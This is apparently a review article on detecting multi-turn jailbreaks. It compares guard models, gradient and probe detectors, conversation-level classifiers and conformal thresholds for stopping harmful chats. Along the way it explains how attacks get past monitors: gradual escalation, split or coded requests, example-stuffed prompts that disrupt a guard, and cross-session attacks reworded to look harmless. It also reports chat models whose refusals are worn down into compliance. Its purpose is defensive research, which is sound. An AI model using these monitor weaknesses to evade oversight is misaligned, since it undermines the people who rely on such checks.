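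Shortening the input helps only if the harmful passage remains. These models' detection rate was 47.8% on the full input, 70.2% on the harmful passage alone, and 24.0% on an equal amount of random neutral text.

With real chatbot conversations as filler, the six models' average detection rate also fell, from 68.7% to 27.3% over the same range of lengths.

One remedy is to split the input into chunks of 64 to 512 words, check each one, and flag the whole input if any chunk is unsafe. This raised average F1 in the chat test from 47.0 to 71.0 when it was used only after the first check had found nothing, with chunk sizes chosen by input length. The guard has to process more tokens, however, and two models that already handled long inputs fairly well gained little or nothing across the team's main tests.

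However, the harmful content in these tests was in a single passage. If a user splits a request over several messages, cutting the conversation into chunks can separate the parts and make the harm harder to detect.

Long inputs can also disrupt the guard. One attack fills a prompt with example exchanges that show the forbidden behaviour. When a guard, YuFeng-XGuard, read these prompts, 88.1% of its outputs were unusable because the examples interfered with its instructions. It caught only 10.6% of the attacks, but it caught all of them when it read the prompts in chunks.

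### A detector that works best on single messages

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* compares input lengths using a detector called GradSafe. GradSafe adds a compliant opening, "Sure", to the user's text and calculates a gradient, which is how the chat model's parameters would have to change to make that opening more likely. Harmful prompts tend to produce gradients that point in similar directions, so GradSafe scores the text by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the average for known harmful prompts. A score of 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The operator needs access to the chat model's parameters.

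The researchers applied GradSafe to windows of one to seven user messages and took the highest score in each conversation. They also applied it to all the user's messages at once. The detector's input never included the model's replies, so a "single-turn" window here means a single user message.

A classifier with a three-message window separated 537 human-written jailbreaks from 183 synthetic harmless conversations with an AUROC of 0.98. The AUROC fell to 0.76 with 2,000 real conversations from WildChat as the comparison set. The threshold that worked best with the synthetic conversations flagged 9% of them and 91% of the WildChat conversations.

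The synthetic conversations were polished exchanges about subjects like cooking and travel, mostly two turns long. The WildChat sample matched the jailbreaks in length and included role-play, emotional discussions and some jailbreak templates. The drop therefore reflects both more realistic content and the loss of conversation length as an easy clue.

The table gives AUROC against the WildChat conversations. The first two columns of results use Llama 3.1 8B as the chat model, and the last uses Qwen2.5-7B. The automated attacks are 149 successful attacks generated with Crescendo, a method that escalates gradually.

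| User messages in the window | Human attacks, Llama | Automated attacks, Llama | Human attacks, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.810 | 0.502 | 0.561 |
| Three | 0.761 | 0.305 | 0.573 |
| Seven | 0.736 | 0.301 | 0.555 |
| All | 0.738 | 0.316 | 0.591 |

For human attacks on Llama, the classifier worked best when given single messages. At a threshold that flagged 10% of harmless conversations, it caught 51% of the attacks this way, compared with 32% when given the full set of messages. Even in conversations with at least seven user messages, it did better with windows of one or two messages than with the full set.

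Dilution is a plausible explanation here too. As a simplified example, suppose one message's gradient matches the harmful direction exactly, and each of k harmless messages adds an equally strong gradient at right angles to it and to the others. The sum's similarity to the harmful direction is then 1/√(k + 1). Three harmless messages reduce it from 1 to 0.5, and fifteen reduce it to 0.25.

In the Qwen results, the full set of messages did best, which doesn't fit the pattern. But every score was close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing, so there was little signal to dilute.

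The automated attacks are a more serious problem for the detector, whose single-message score of 0.502 on them was no better than chance. With longer windows, it ranked these attacks below ordinary conversations. The attackers' messages were neutral and formal, and the harmful content appeared in the replies, which the detector didn't read. Human attackers more often sent at least one message with a recognisable sign of harm. The advantage of short windows depends on such a message, so it doesn't show that context is unnecessary.

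Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of about 0.45 on the human attacks, worse than chance, when it was given the same user messages. The test left out the replies that the guard is designed to check, so the result is weak evidence of how it performs in normal use.

### When earlier messages help

Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, found the opposite pattern. Their detector represents a text as a point in space and checks whether that point is closer to groups of harmful examples or harmless ones. They tested it on 896 conversations where the attacks used word-substitution codes and spread the instructions over several messages. They counted a conversation as flagged if the detector flagged it at least once.

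| Input at each step | Accuracy | Attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current user message | 77.2% | 6.3% | 51.2% |
| All user messages so far | 89.3% | 4.2% | 22.0% |

The earlier messages helped in both directions, which makes sense for these attacks because a message in code may be unreadable without the earlier one that explains the code. The detector had also learned from complete prompts, so the accumulated messages looked more like its training data than isolated fragments did.

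A second classifier using the same text representation flagged every conversation, whichever input it received. Its threshold, set on complete prompts, didn't suit the step-by-step test. Repeated checks also give any detector more chances to raise a false alarm, so a threshold that works for one check may be too low for a whole conversation.

### Training guards on compressed conversations

In *Defensive M2S*, Kim (2026) trained three guard models to read compressed conversations. The method discards the chat model's replies and lists the user's messages with hyphens, with numbers or in the format of a short Python program. Kim trained the guards on 779 conversations, about half of them harmful, and tested them on 2,037 samples from SafeDialBench, a collection of multi-turn jailbreaks. The table gives the average detection rate over three training runs.

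| Guard model | Full conversation | Hyphens | Numbers | Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |
| Nemotron | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |

The best compressed version, Qwen3Guard with the hyphen format, processed an average of 173 tokens per conversation instead of 3,231. Replacing the hyphens with numbers cut its detection rate by 60 percentage points, even though the messages were the same. Training on all three formats didn't solve the problem, since Qwen3Guard then caught only 31.4% of attacks in the hyphen format. Nemotron's detection rate with hyphens ranged from 43% to 90% between training runs.

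Kim reports no false-positive rate for SafeDialBench, so Qwen3Guard, which caught 93.8% of the attacks, may also have flagged many harmless conversations. The only test that included harmless conversations used a small set, on which Llama Guard with the hyphen format caught 98% of 102 attacks and wrongly flagged one of 93 harmless conversations. With the same format, Llama Guard caught only 24.1% of attacks on SafeDialBench, so its result on the small set does not reliably predict how well it detects other attacks.

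Compression also cut the number of training tokens from 15.7 million to about 169,000. Much of that 93-fold reduction comes from the choice of baseline. Kim assumes that a developer would have to generate a reply to every message and then train the guard on the conversation as it stood after each turn. In Kim's theoretical example of ten turns, with 100 tokens in each message and reply, this takes 21,000 tokens, compared with 1,000 for the compressed method. If the replies already existed and the guard were trained once on the complete conversation, the baseline would take 2,000.

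Discarding the replies also removes useful context. If a user asks about "the second one" in a list the chat model wrote, the compressed text no longer shows which item the user means. Kim acknowledges that the guard may also miss signs that the model has begun to comply. User messages can show whether someone tried to get forbidden help, but they aren't direct evidence of whether the model provided it.

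### Harm spread over separate conversations

Even a full transcript covers only one conversation. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested detectors on attacks spread over separate sessions with AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. One detector read each session alone, another read the complete log of all sessions, and a third read up to 50 passages selected as the most informative.

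The detection rates of the first two detectors fell by about half when the attacks were rewritten to look less suspicious within each session. The complete log fit well within the model's input limit, so the second detector had all the evidence and still missed attacks. The detector with selected passages did best on both the original and the rewritten attacks. The test had only 54 scenarios in each set and used one family of models, so it provides early evidence that selecting passages helps, but not a reliable estimate of how much.

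Joining sessions also creates a risk, because messages that are harmless in their own sessions can combine into an instruction aimed at the detector.

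## Detectors that score the whole conversation

Developers can build a detector specifically for conversations instead of giving a guard model more text. Such a detector uses the order of the messages and who wrote each one. Some of these detectors have very high test scores, but several of the tests were easier than real traffic would be.

### Message summaries with access to the words

Hu and colleagues at the security company Zscaler built a detector with two levels. The first is an existing multilingual language model with 278 million parameters. It reads each message separately, with a marker showing whether the user or the chat model wrote it. It produces a list of 768 numbers that summarizes the message, and a similar list for each of the message's first 256 tokens.

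The second level is a small four-layer transformer. It receives up to 24 message summaries, each tagged with its position and speaker, and an extra slot where it builds a summary of the conversation. In each layer, self-attention compares the summaries with one another, which can reveal that a user has returned to a subject the chat model refused to discuss several messages earlier. Cross-attention then compares the summaries with the individual tokens of every message, in case a summary has lost an important detail. The detector adds a weighted average of the messages to the conversation summary and turns the result into a probability that the conversation is a jailbreak.

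With 24 messages, self-attention compares 25 items with one another, or 625 pairs per layer, and cross-attention compares the 25 items with 6,144 tokens, or 153,600 pairs. Both figures are much smaller than the 1.6 million pairs for encoding the messages separately or the 37.7 million for encoding the full transcript.

The team trained the detector on 98,626 conversations, about half of them jailbreaks. A conversation counted as a jailbreak if any reply contained harmful content that the user had obtained by manipulation. The harmless conversations included "hard negatives", which resemble attacks because they are long, become steadily more specific or contain polite follow-ups.

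In use, the detector scores the conversation up to and including the user's latest message. An operator can therefore act before the user sees the chat model's reply, but the score can't reflect whether the model refused the latest request.

The table compares the detector with general models and with simplified versions of itself, on 5,856 jailbreaks and 8,182 harmless conversations.

| Detector | Jailbreaks detected | Harmless conversations flagged |
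|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Self-attention only | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Cross-attention only | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Average of the message summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, checking intent, harm and known tactics | 47.1% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four messages only | 36.2% | 3.4% |

The full detector's F1 was 0.9394. The paper reports 0.869 for Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the general models, but the precision and recall it lists for that model give an F1 of 0.840. The detector's lead is therefore about 0.10, rather than the 0.07 in the paper.

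Self-attention accounts for most of the detection rate, and adding cross-attention nearly halves the false alarms. The number of layers matters much less. The detector caught 90.3% of jailbreaks with one layer, 89.8% with three and 92.1% with four.

The version that averages the summaries ignores the order of the messages, but it detected almost as many jailbreaks as Opus 4.7 and raised fewer false alarms. The detector's lead over general models therefore probably comes more from training on similar conversations than from its design.

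The comparison also lacks a model that was trained on the same data and reads the full transcript as one sequence. The closest baseline is Llama 3.3, which was not trained on that data and was given only four messages. The results show that the two-level design works and saves computation, but not that it catches more than a trained model given the full transcript would.

Hu and colleagues describe the test as out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs from the training data. That description seems generous, because the team generated about 55% of the test jailbreaks itself and several types appear in both sets, such as gradual escalation and a single harmful message inserted late in a harmless conversation. The team removed test conversations that shared a first or last user message, or the first two or last two messages, with the training data, but this filter could miss conversations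 that repeat a plot in different words.

The false-positive rate of 2.8% means that about 230 harmless conversations were flagged. Around 1,250 of the harmless conversations were hard negatives, which look like attacks, and the paper doesn't give a separate rate for them. If all the false positives were hard negatives, the rate for that group would be over 18%.

### Drift, disclosure and falling refusals

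Conversational Risk Accumulation, a framework by Mishra and colleagues, calculates three signals after each turn and combines them into a risk score.

The first signal measures how far the conversation has moved from its starting point. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, encodes the user's stated aim as e₀ and a summary of the conversation at turn t as eₜ:

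drift(t) = 1 − cos(e₀, eₜ)

Drift is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite directions. A conversation that moves from protecting a shop's stock to stealing it might have low drift, because the subject has barely changed.

The second signal measures how much the chat model has disclosed about particular people, organisations and places. Each disclosed attribute adds a weight of 0.05 if it is public, 0.10 if internal, 0.20 if confidential and 0.35 if restricted. For entity k, wₖ is the total weight disclosed so far, and aₖ is the share of its possible attributes that the model has disclosed:

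information(t) = Σ wₖaₖ² / Σ wₖ(max)

Squaring the share makes a nearly complete profile count for much more than a few scattered facts. If the only entity is a person with four attributes, one at each level of sensitivity, disclosing the two least sensitive gives a score of 0.05. Adding the confidential attribute raises the score to 0.28, and then adding the restricted one raises it to 1.

The third signal looks for a chat model that is refusing less often. Each reply gets a 1 if it refuses or hedges and a 0 if it doesn't, and the program fits a straight line through the labels in a recent window, six turns wide by default:

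refusal trend(t) = −slope of the line

The paper is inconsistent about whether a label of 1 means refusal or compliance, but the formula works only if it means refusal. Three refusals followed by three compliant replies give a trend of 0.26.

The default risk score is a weighted sum:

risk(t) = 0.35 × drift(t)/2 + 0.45 × information(t) + 0.20 × σ(κ × refusal trend(t))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and κ controls its steepness. With a drift of 0.6, three of the four attributes disclosed, the refusal trend above and κ set to 5, the risk is 0.39. The suggested warning threshold is 0.45.

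Because σ(0) is 0.5, a chat model whose refusals haven't changed still adds 0.10 to the risk. The paper's example of a harmless conversation averages 0.076, so the example can't have followed the formula exactly.

To test the framework, the team generated 1,200 conversations with eight user messages each. Half were harmful, and the other half were harmless conversations on matching topics. In the harmful ones, the user split a request across messages, wore down the model's refusals or collected facts about someone. The formula's AUROC was 0.60, not much better than guessing. At a threshold meant to catch 90% of the harmful conversations, it flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones.

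The program did worst on collected facts, with an AUROC of 0.16. The harmless conversations were about famous people such as Marie Curie and contained many names and places, while the harmful ones were about invented people. The program therefore found more disclosed information in the harmless conversations.

The refusal signal was also crude because it relied on a list of keywords. The keyword labels agreed with Llama Guard 3's safety labels on only 11.5% of 200 extracts, with a kappa of zero.

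The team then replaced the fixed formula with CRA-Net, a small neural network that updates an internal state after each turn. Its inputs are the three signals and five other numbers, including the length of the reply and the score from an ordinary single-turn classifier. CRA-Net reached an AUROC of 0.993 on the same benchmark. Its AUROC fell to 0.829 when GPT-4o mini reworded the templates behind the conversations, so the network had partly learned the templates. A variant trained to keep information about the attack type out of its internal state scored 0.919 on both the original and reworded versions.

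GPT-4o mini separated both versions perfectly just by reading the transcripts, and small guard models did almost as well on a later version with more types of attack.

CRA-Net isn't clearly faster, either. The network runs in a fraction of a millisecond, but calculating its signals takes 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn conversation and 1.7 seconds per turn in a 128-turn conversation. Llama Guard processed a complete eight-turn transcript in 84 milliseconds. The better argument for the framework is that a reviewer can see which signal rose and when.

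### Judging a reply with its context

Anthropic's exchange classifier first scores the prompt alone. It then checks the reply in small batches of tokens as the chat model generates it, evaluating each batch together with the text before it.

The coded replies this classifier is meant to catch can also be less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the reply. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. The difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

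In the final version of the system, the light first check is a linear probe that reads every layer of the chat model. The chat model has already processed the conversation to write the next token, so its internal signals carry some of that context and the probe adds very little computation. On a 27-billion-parameter model, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter guard would need about 8 billion.

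If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange. The system then combines their log-odds:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Combining the probe with the classifier worked better than using either alone on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. The probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe could catch some attacks that the classifier missed.

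Anthropic ran this version on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 without letting it block anything. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. It used 3.5% as much computation as the older pair of input and output classifiers.

Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported in 2025. But their rebuilt version of the older system refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the first exchange classifier refused 0.038%. Most of the apparent improvement therefore doesn't come from the new design.

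Testers found one serious vulnerability in the new system in about 198,000 attempts, over an estimated 1,736 hours. An earlier two-stage version had five in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, testers would have found one or none in the new system about half the time, so the result doesn't show that the new system is more robust, only that the large reduction in computation didn't make it dramatically weaker. Outside the bounty programme, experts using automated tools found attacks on the earlier version that worked across all the target questions.

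The tests covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper also doesn't separate single-message attacks from those spread over several messages, so it gives no detection rate for multi-turn jailbreaks.

### Marking the moment of harm

Most training data give each conversation a single label, even if its first ten messages are harmless. Suppose two conversations open with the same questions about shop security, and only one goes on to shoplifting. The shared opening is then labeled harmful in one and harmless in the other, so a detector trained on both learns to give it about a 50% probability of being harmful. If the detector has to decide during the conversation, it may raise an alarm before anything harmful has happened.

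Anthropic's probe avoids this through its training penalty, which averages the scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word can't dominate, and then weights each token in proportion to the exponential of its averaged score. In a harmful exchange, a token with log-odds of 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with log-odds of −4. The probe can therefore give the harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty, as long as it gives the harmful part a high one. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets most of the weight and therefore a large penalty.

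CRA-Net uses a simpler rule that gives later turns more weight. In an eight-turn conversation, the first turn has an eighth of the weight of the last. This suits gradual escalation but works less well if the harm comes early.

Developers can also mark in the data where a conversation becomes harmful. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner. A language model played the user and pressured ten chat models in conversations of one to seven turns. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged each conversation and listed the harmful replies. Harm included manipulation and control as well as subjects like self-harm.

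For each harmful conversation, the team found the first harmful reply and made two training examples. The one labeled "safe" ends with the previous reply, and the one labeled "unsafe" ends with the harmful reply. The team discarded any later turns. If the first reply in the conversation was harmful, the team made only an unsafe example.

The location of the cut matters because harm often came late. The first reply was harmful in only 16% of the harmful seven-turn conversations, and in 44% the first harmful reply came after the third turn. A label on the whole conversation would mark all the turns before it as harmful too.

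The resulting guard model, CompanionGuard, is Llama Guard 3 trained further on 16,846 of these examples. The team also trained a second version on the same number of examples, but with full conversations. Cutting the conversations reduced the false-positive rate on 329 safe extracts from 45.9% to 27.1% and raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. The published figures imply that it also lowered the detection rate, from about 80% to 74%, so the guard flagged both safe and unsafe extracts less often.

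A false-positive rate of 27% would be far too high for most services, but many of the safe extracts end just before a conversation goes wrong, so they are probably harder to classify than ordinary chat. On two collections of real companion conversations, CompanionGuard had F1 scores of 0.42 and 0.59, compared with 0.77 on its own test set.

The method also depends on the judge finding the first offending reply. People checked its verdicts on 390 conversations and agreed with it closely (kappa of 0.95), but they labelled each conversation as a whole, so their agreement doesn't show that the judge found the right reply. A request split into harmless pieces is harder still, because there may be no offending reply where the conversation can be cut.

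### When length gives the answer away

A detector can get a perfect score using length alone if the harmful conversations in a test are longer than the others. This happened with data derived from the 1,400 attacks in *CoSafe* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024). These attacks rely on references to earlier messages, and they succeeded against five open models between 13.9% and 56% of the time.

Mishra and colleagues used a public collection of 1,800 conversations based on these attacks. The 750 gradual attacks each had three user messages, while the 1,050 comparison conversations each had one. Counting user messages was therefore enough to get an AUROC of 1, so the 0.9999 scored by the framework's fixed formula is weak evidence that it can detect attacks.

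The comparison group contained many direct requests for harmful help, so the test measured whether a detector could tell gradual attacks from direct ones. Given the text, GPT-4o mini scored only 0.66, probably because it correctly flagged many of the direct requests as harmful.

The threshold from this test flagged all 120 conversations in a sample of ordinary chats from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users had shared publicly. When the team compared the gradual attacks with harmless ShareGPT chats that also had three user messages, the formula's AUROC fell to 0.08. The formula usually scored the harmless chats higher than the attacks because people change the subject in ordinary conversation, and it counts that as drift.

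Mishra and colleagues tried to stop CRA-Net from using conversation length. They added a second output that predicts the number of turns from the network's internal state, and trained the network to change that state so the prediction becomes harder. It is unclear how much this helped. In the generated benchmark, where every conversation has eight user messages, removing this correction lowered the AUROC from 0.993 to 0.881 on the original wording but raised it from 0.829 to 0.931 on the reworded version.

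Hu and colleagues added 278 long harmless conversations to their test for the same reason, but they don't report how well length alone would predict jailbreaks. They found that the detector's attention to late messages was up to 16 times as high in jailbreaks as in harmless conversations, and concluded that it had learned to detect escalation. But part of that difference may simply reflect length. More than a third of the harmless conversations in the full test set come from a source with at most 14 messages per conversation, so they have no 21st message.

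### New attacks and real traffic

The fairest test of CRA-Net used the 750 gradual attacks and 222 harmless ShareGPT chats, all with three user messages. Mishra and colleagues trained the network only on generated conversations. They describe the test attacks as human-written, although the abstract of the original *CoSafe* paper doesn't say who wrote them.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.997 |
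| CRA-Net | 0.919 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.695 |
| Fixed formula | 0.063 |

CRA-Net's score shows that it learned something that applies beyond its own templates, but an operator also needs a threshold for flagging chats. With the threshold from the generated data, CRA-Net caught only 20.7% of the attacks and flagged 1.8% of the harmless chats. Catching 90% of the attacks required a new threshold, which flagged 16.2% of the harmless chats. That threshold was chosen using the test labels, which an operator wouldn't have for a new attack.

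The paper also reports that Qwen3Guard flags every harmless chat at a threshold that catches 90% of attacks. That can't be right if Qwen3Guard's AUROC is 0.997, which would allow a false-positive rate of a few percent at most. Operators therefore can't use the table to estimate how many false alarms to expect from Qwen3Guard.

The harmless chats were probably also too easy to classify, because the team had removed those with unsafe keywords. This would tend to exclude chats like that of the shop owner who asks about thieves, which are the hardest to tell from attacks.

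A stricter test of how well a detector handles new attacks is to leave one attack type out of its training data. CRA-Net still separated conversations that wear down refusals perfectly from harmless ones when it had not trained on that type. For split requests, its AUROC was 0.447, slightly worse than guessing. For collected facts it was zero, so every harmful conversation scored below every harmless one. On the reworded conversations, training on four types instead of two raised the average AUROC for the unseen type from 0.38 to 0.63, but the AUROC for split requests was still only 0.34.

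*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) found that the same 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model did poorly on two unfamiliar kinds of input, policies written by operators and logs of AI agents using tools. The team rewrote each of 1,000 safety cases in formats such as a prompt, a conversation and an agent log, and trained the model to treat the versions alike. This raised its F1 by an average of 45 points on three tests of unfamiliar formats and barely changed its results on ordinary prompts and replies. None of the three tests consisted of ordinary multi-turn chat, so they don't contradict the 0.997, but they show that a high score in one format may not carry over to another.

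Most of these results also come from fixed collections of attacks. A real attacker who gets blocked can change tactics and try again. Of the systems here, only Anthropic's was attacked by people who did this.

Real traffic would also contain far fewer attacks than the tests do. Jailbreaks made up 42% of the conversations in Hu and colleagues' tests. If they made up 0.1% of real traffic, the detector would flag about 29,000 of every million conversations at the same error rates, and only about 3% of those flags would be correct. Anthropic's system flagged only about 500 of every million queries, but Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of those flags were correct or how many real attacks the system missed.

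## Deciding when to stop a conversation

A detector that scores a conversation after every turn can raise a false alarm at any turn. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns, its errors are independent, and the service ends a conversation at the first flag. The service would then stop 18.2% of harmless 20-turn conversations (1 − 0.99²⁰).

A guard with a low error rate on single messages can still disrupt long chats. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a paper on guards for encrypted conversations, reports a test in which Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.83%. If errors were independent across turns, that rate would stop 31% of harmless 20-turn conversations. A per-session rate, such as the under 5% that Anthropic gave for Claude Fable 5, already includes this build-up.

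### When errors repeat

A classifier's errors within a conversation are rarely independent, because the subject and the user's style change little. A classifier that reprocesses the history at every turn can also misjudge the same phrase each time. Anthropic runs its Fable 5 checks on everything the model processes, including files and search results, so one harmless document could be wrongly flagged more than once.

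If a classifier wrongly flagged the same conversations on every turn, a 1% false-positive rate per turn would stop only 1% of harmless conversations, whatever their length. Real services fall between that 1% and the 18.2% that would be stopped over 20 turns if errors were independent. Suppose 90% of harmless conversations concern everyday subjects, with a false-positive rate of 0.1% per turn, and 10% concern sensitive ones, with a rate of 9.1%. The average rate is still 1%. If errors were independent within each group, the service would stop about 10% of all harmless conversations over 20 turns, but 85% of the sensitive ones. Correlation between errors lowers the total but concentrates the false alarms on people like a shop owner who asks about thieves.

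*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (Subramanian, Islam and Khan, 2026) presents a model that marks the user messages that push a conversation toward an unsafe reply. On 587 harmless conversations designed to be difficult, the model wrongly marked 19.8% of user messages. It marked at least one message in 42.2% of the conversations, compared with the roughly 75% expected if errors were independent and each conversation had about six messages.

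### A limit on false alarms for the whole conversation

An operator can set the threshold to limit false alarms per conversation. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes two ways to set such a threshold for a monitor that repeatedly checks an image generator while it produces a picture.

The simpler way to limit false alarms is to divide the permitted error rate among the checks. A limit of 5% over 20 turns becomes 0.25% per turn. This works however the errors are related, but it is stricter than necessary when errors tend to recur in the same conversation, and the operator has to fix a maximum length in advance. The other way is to take the most suspicious score that each harmless conversation reached at any turn and set the threshold so that few of these scores cross it. This accounts for the correlation between errors automatically.

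*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies the second idea to chat models. Its rule accepts a threshold that flags k of n harmless conversations only if (k + 1)/(n + 1) is no higher than the limit. With 99 harmless conversations and a limit of 5%, the threshold may flag at most four. This keeps the expected share of harmless conversations flagged within the limit, on average over possible calibration sets (the labelled conversations used to choose the threshold). A stricter version keeps that share within the limit for all but a chosen small fraction of those sets.

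The team tested the rule on conversations in which people had tried to jailbreak a model, with Llama Guard scoring the conversation at each turn. False alarms stayed within the limit, but the detection rate stayed below 80%, because even a well-chosen threshold can't compensate for scores that don't separate harmful conversations from harmless ones well enough.

*E-valuator* (2025) instead uses a program that estimates, after each step, how much more likely the scores so far would be in a bad conversation than in a good one. In the basic version, the program raises an alarm when this ratio reaches one divided by the false-alarm limit, which is 20 for a limit of 5%. If the ratio were exact, the limit would hold for conversations of any length, but the program has to estimate it, and errors can push the false-alarm rate above the limit. Schirmer and colleagues found that this happened at limits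 of 5% and 10% when they monitored one model's mathematical reasoning. Their simple threshold also raised correct alarms earlier than E-valuator did.

A threshold chosen on one set of conversations may not work on another. Mishra and colleagues set thresholds on their generated benchmark to catch 90% of attacks, then applied them to about 1,000 ordinary ShareGPT chats. Their fixed formula flagged none of these chats, although it had flagged every chat in another ShareGPT test with a different threshold. CRA-Net flagged 11.6%, and 20.0% when its threshold was set on the reworded benchmark instead.

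### How Conf-Guard sets its threshold

A limit on false alarms does not control how many attacks get through. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a rule that limits missed attacks, but an alarm counts as a success even if it comes after the user has seen the harmful reply. The method in *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) aims to stop a chosen share of attacks before the first unsafe reply reaches the user.

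Conf-Guard can use almost any score that changes as the conversation develops, and a low score means danger. After the chat model writes a reply, the detector scores the conversation including that reply. If the score is at or below the threshold λ, the service withholds the reply and ends the conversation. Let τ(λ) be the number of replies the user sees with that threshold, and τ* the number of replies before the first unsafe one. The stop is in time if τ(λ) ≤ τ*. For example, if the fourth reply is the first unsafe one, the user may see at most three.

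To choose λ, the operator collects n malicious conversations and labels the first unsafe reply in each. For a target share γ, Conf-Guard takes the smallest λ that satisfies:

number of calibration conversations with τ(λ) ≤ τ* ≥ γ × (n + 1)

The smallest such λ is the least strict threshold that meets the target. With 99 conversations and a target of 95%, the threshold must stop at least 95 of them in time. The table gives the required number for other cases.

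| Calibration conversations | Target of 90% | Target of 95% | Target of 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | Stops everything | Stops everything |
| 60 | 55 | 58 | Stops everything |
| 99 | 90 | 95 | 99 |
| 416 | 376 | 397 | 413 |

A 99% target requires at least 99 conversations. With 98, the formula requires 98.01 timely stops, which is more than the number of conversations, so the method uses a threshold that stops every conversation before the first reply.

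A new malicious conversation is guaranteed to end in time with probability at least γ. The reasoning depends only on ranks. Each conversation has a least strict threshold that would stop it in time. When the 99 calibration conversations and the new one are ranked by that threshold, from least to most strict, the new one is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. The chosen threshold is strict enough for the first 95. The method applies conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods whose guarantees don't depend on how the data are distributed.

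The 95% is an average over both calibration sets and kinds of attack. If the scores have no ties and the conversations are independent, about one in ten calibration sets of 99 produces a threshold with a true rate below roughly 92%. If 5% of attacks concerned weapons, Conf-Guard could miss all of them and still meet the target by stopping all the others.

The chat model's refusals also count toward the target. If the model refused throughout 50 of the 99 calibration attacks, the threshold would have to stop only 45 of the other 49.

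An operator can save computation by deciding, before the chat model replies, whether to stop the conversation. The labels then mark the first malicious user message instead of the first unsafe reply, so the guarantee is about what the user attempted.

### What the target costs in false refusals

Stopping every conversation immediately would meet any target, so Conf-Guard is useful only if it lets harmless conversations continue. The false refusal rate is Zhang and colleagues' term for the share of harmless conversations that are stopped.

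They tested the method on two sets of generated attacks and one set of human attacks. In the generated sets, one language model attacked another using 13 known strategies. The human set combined user messages from a public jailbreak collection with new replies from a Gemini model, and its harmless conversations came from WildChat. They made two versions of each set, one with an ordinary chat model and one with a model instructed to comply at the end. The table shows attack success rates for the compliant versions, with each threshold set to stop 5% of harmless conversations.

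| Classifier | Human attacks | Gemini attacks | GPT attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B, current turn | 68.5% | 47.6% | 28.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B, with history | 69.7% | 73.1% | 59.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5, with history | 68.5% | 51.0% | 53.8% |
| HarmBench classifier, current turn | 87.6% | 19.7% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, current turn | 56.2% | 21.2% | 9.6% |
| WildGuard, current turn | 62.9% | 13.0% | 3.8% |
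| Conf-Guard, best version | 47.2% | 12.5% | 3.4% |

Including the conversation history made Llama Guard much worse on the generated attacks and made little difference on the human ones. This may be partly because harmless text dilutes the harmful content, which weakens guards on long inputs. Allowing more false refusals didn't help much when the history was included. On the Gemini attacks, raising the false refusal rate from 1% to 15% cut attack success from 59.6% to 31.7% without history, but only from 75.5% to 62.0% with it.

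The best version of Conf-Guard combines WildGuard's score with a measure of how unusual the reply is compared with harmless ones. On each generated set, it detects one more attack out of 208 than WildGuard alone. On the 89 human attacks, the difference is larger but depends on the false refusal rate.

| Harmless conversations stopped | Attack success, WildGuard alone | Attack success, Conf-Guard |
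|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| 5% | 62.9% | 47.2% |
| 10% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| 15% | 19.1% | 19.1% |

Stopping 95% of these human attacks would mean also stopping more than 15% of harmless conversations. At a false refusal rate of 5%, the highest target this version could support was stopping about 45% of the attacks.

The results on generated attacks probably understate false refusals. The harmless conversations in that data came from a model told to ask clear questions about a topic. GPT-4.1, acting as a guard, flagged none of them, but it flagged 13.5% of the harmless WildChat conversations in the compliant human set.

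Zhang and colleagues checked the guarantee on 78 combinations of dataset, classifier and setting and found no significant violation. It also held in a test with as few as 15 calibration conversations, and the results with 60 were close to those with 416.

### When attackers change

The guarantee requires the calibration conversations and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change the probabilities. The turns within a conversation can still depend on one another, so an attacker may adapt as the conversation goes on. The assumption would hold if, for example, the attackers in the calibration conversations and the new one were drawn at random from the same pool.

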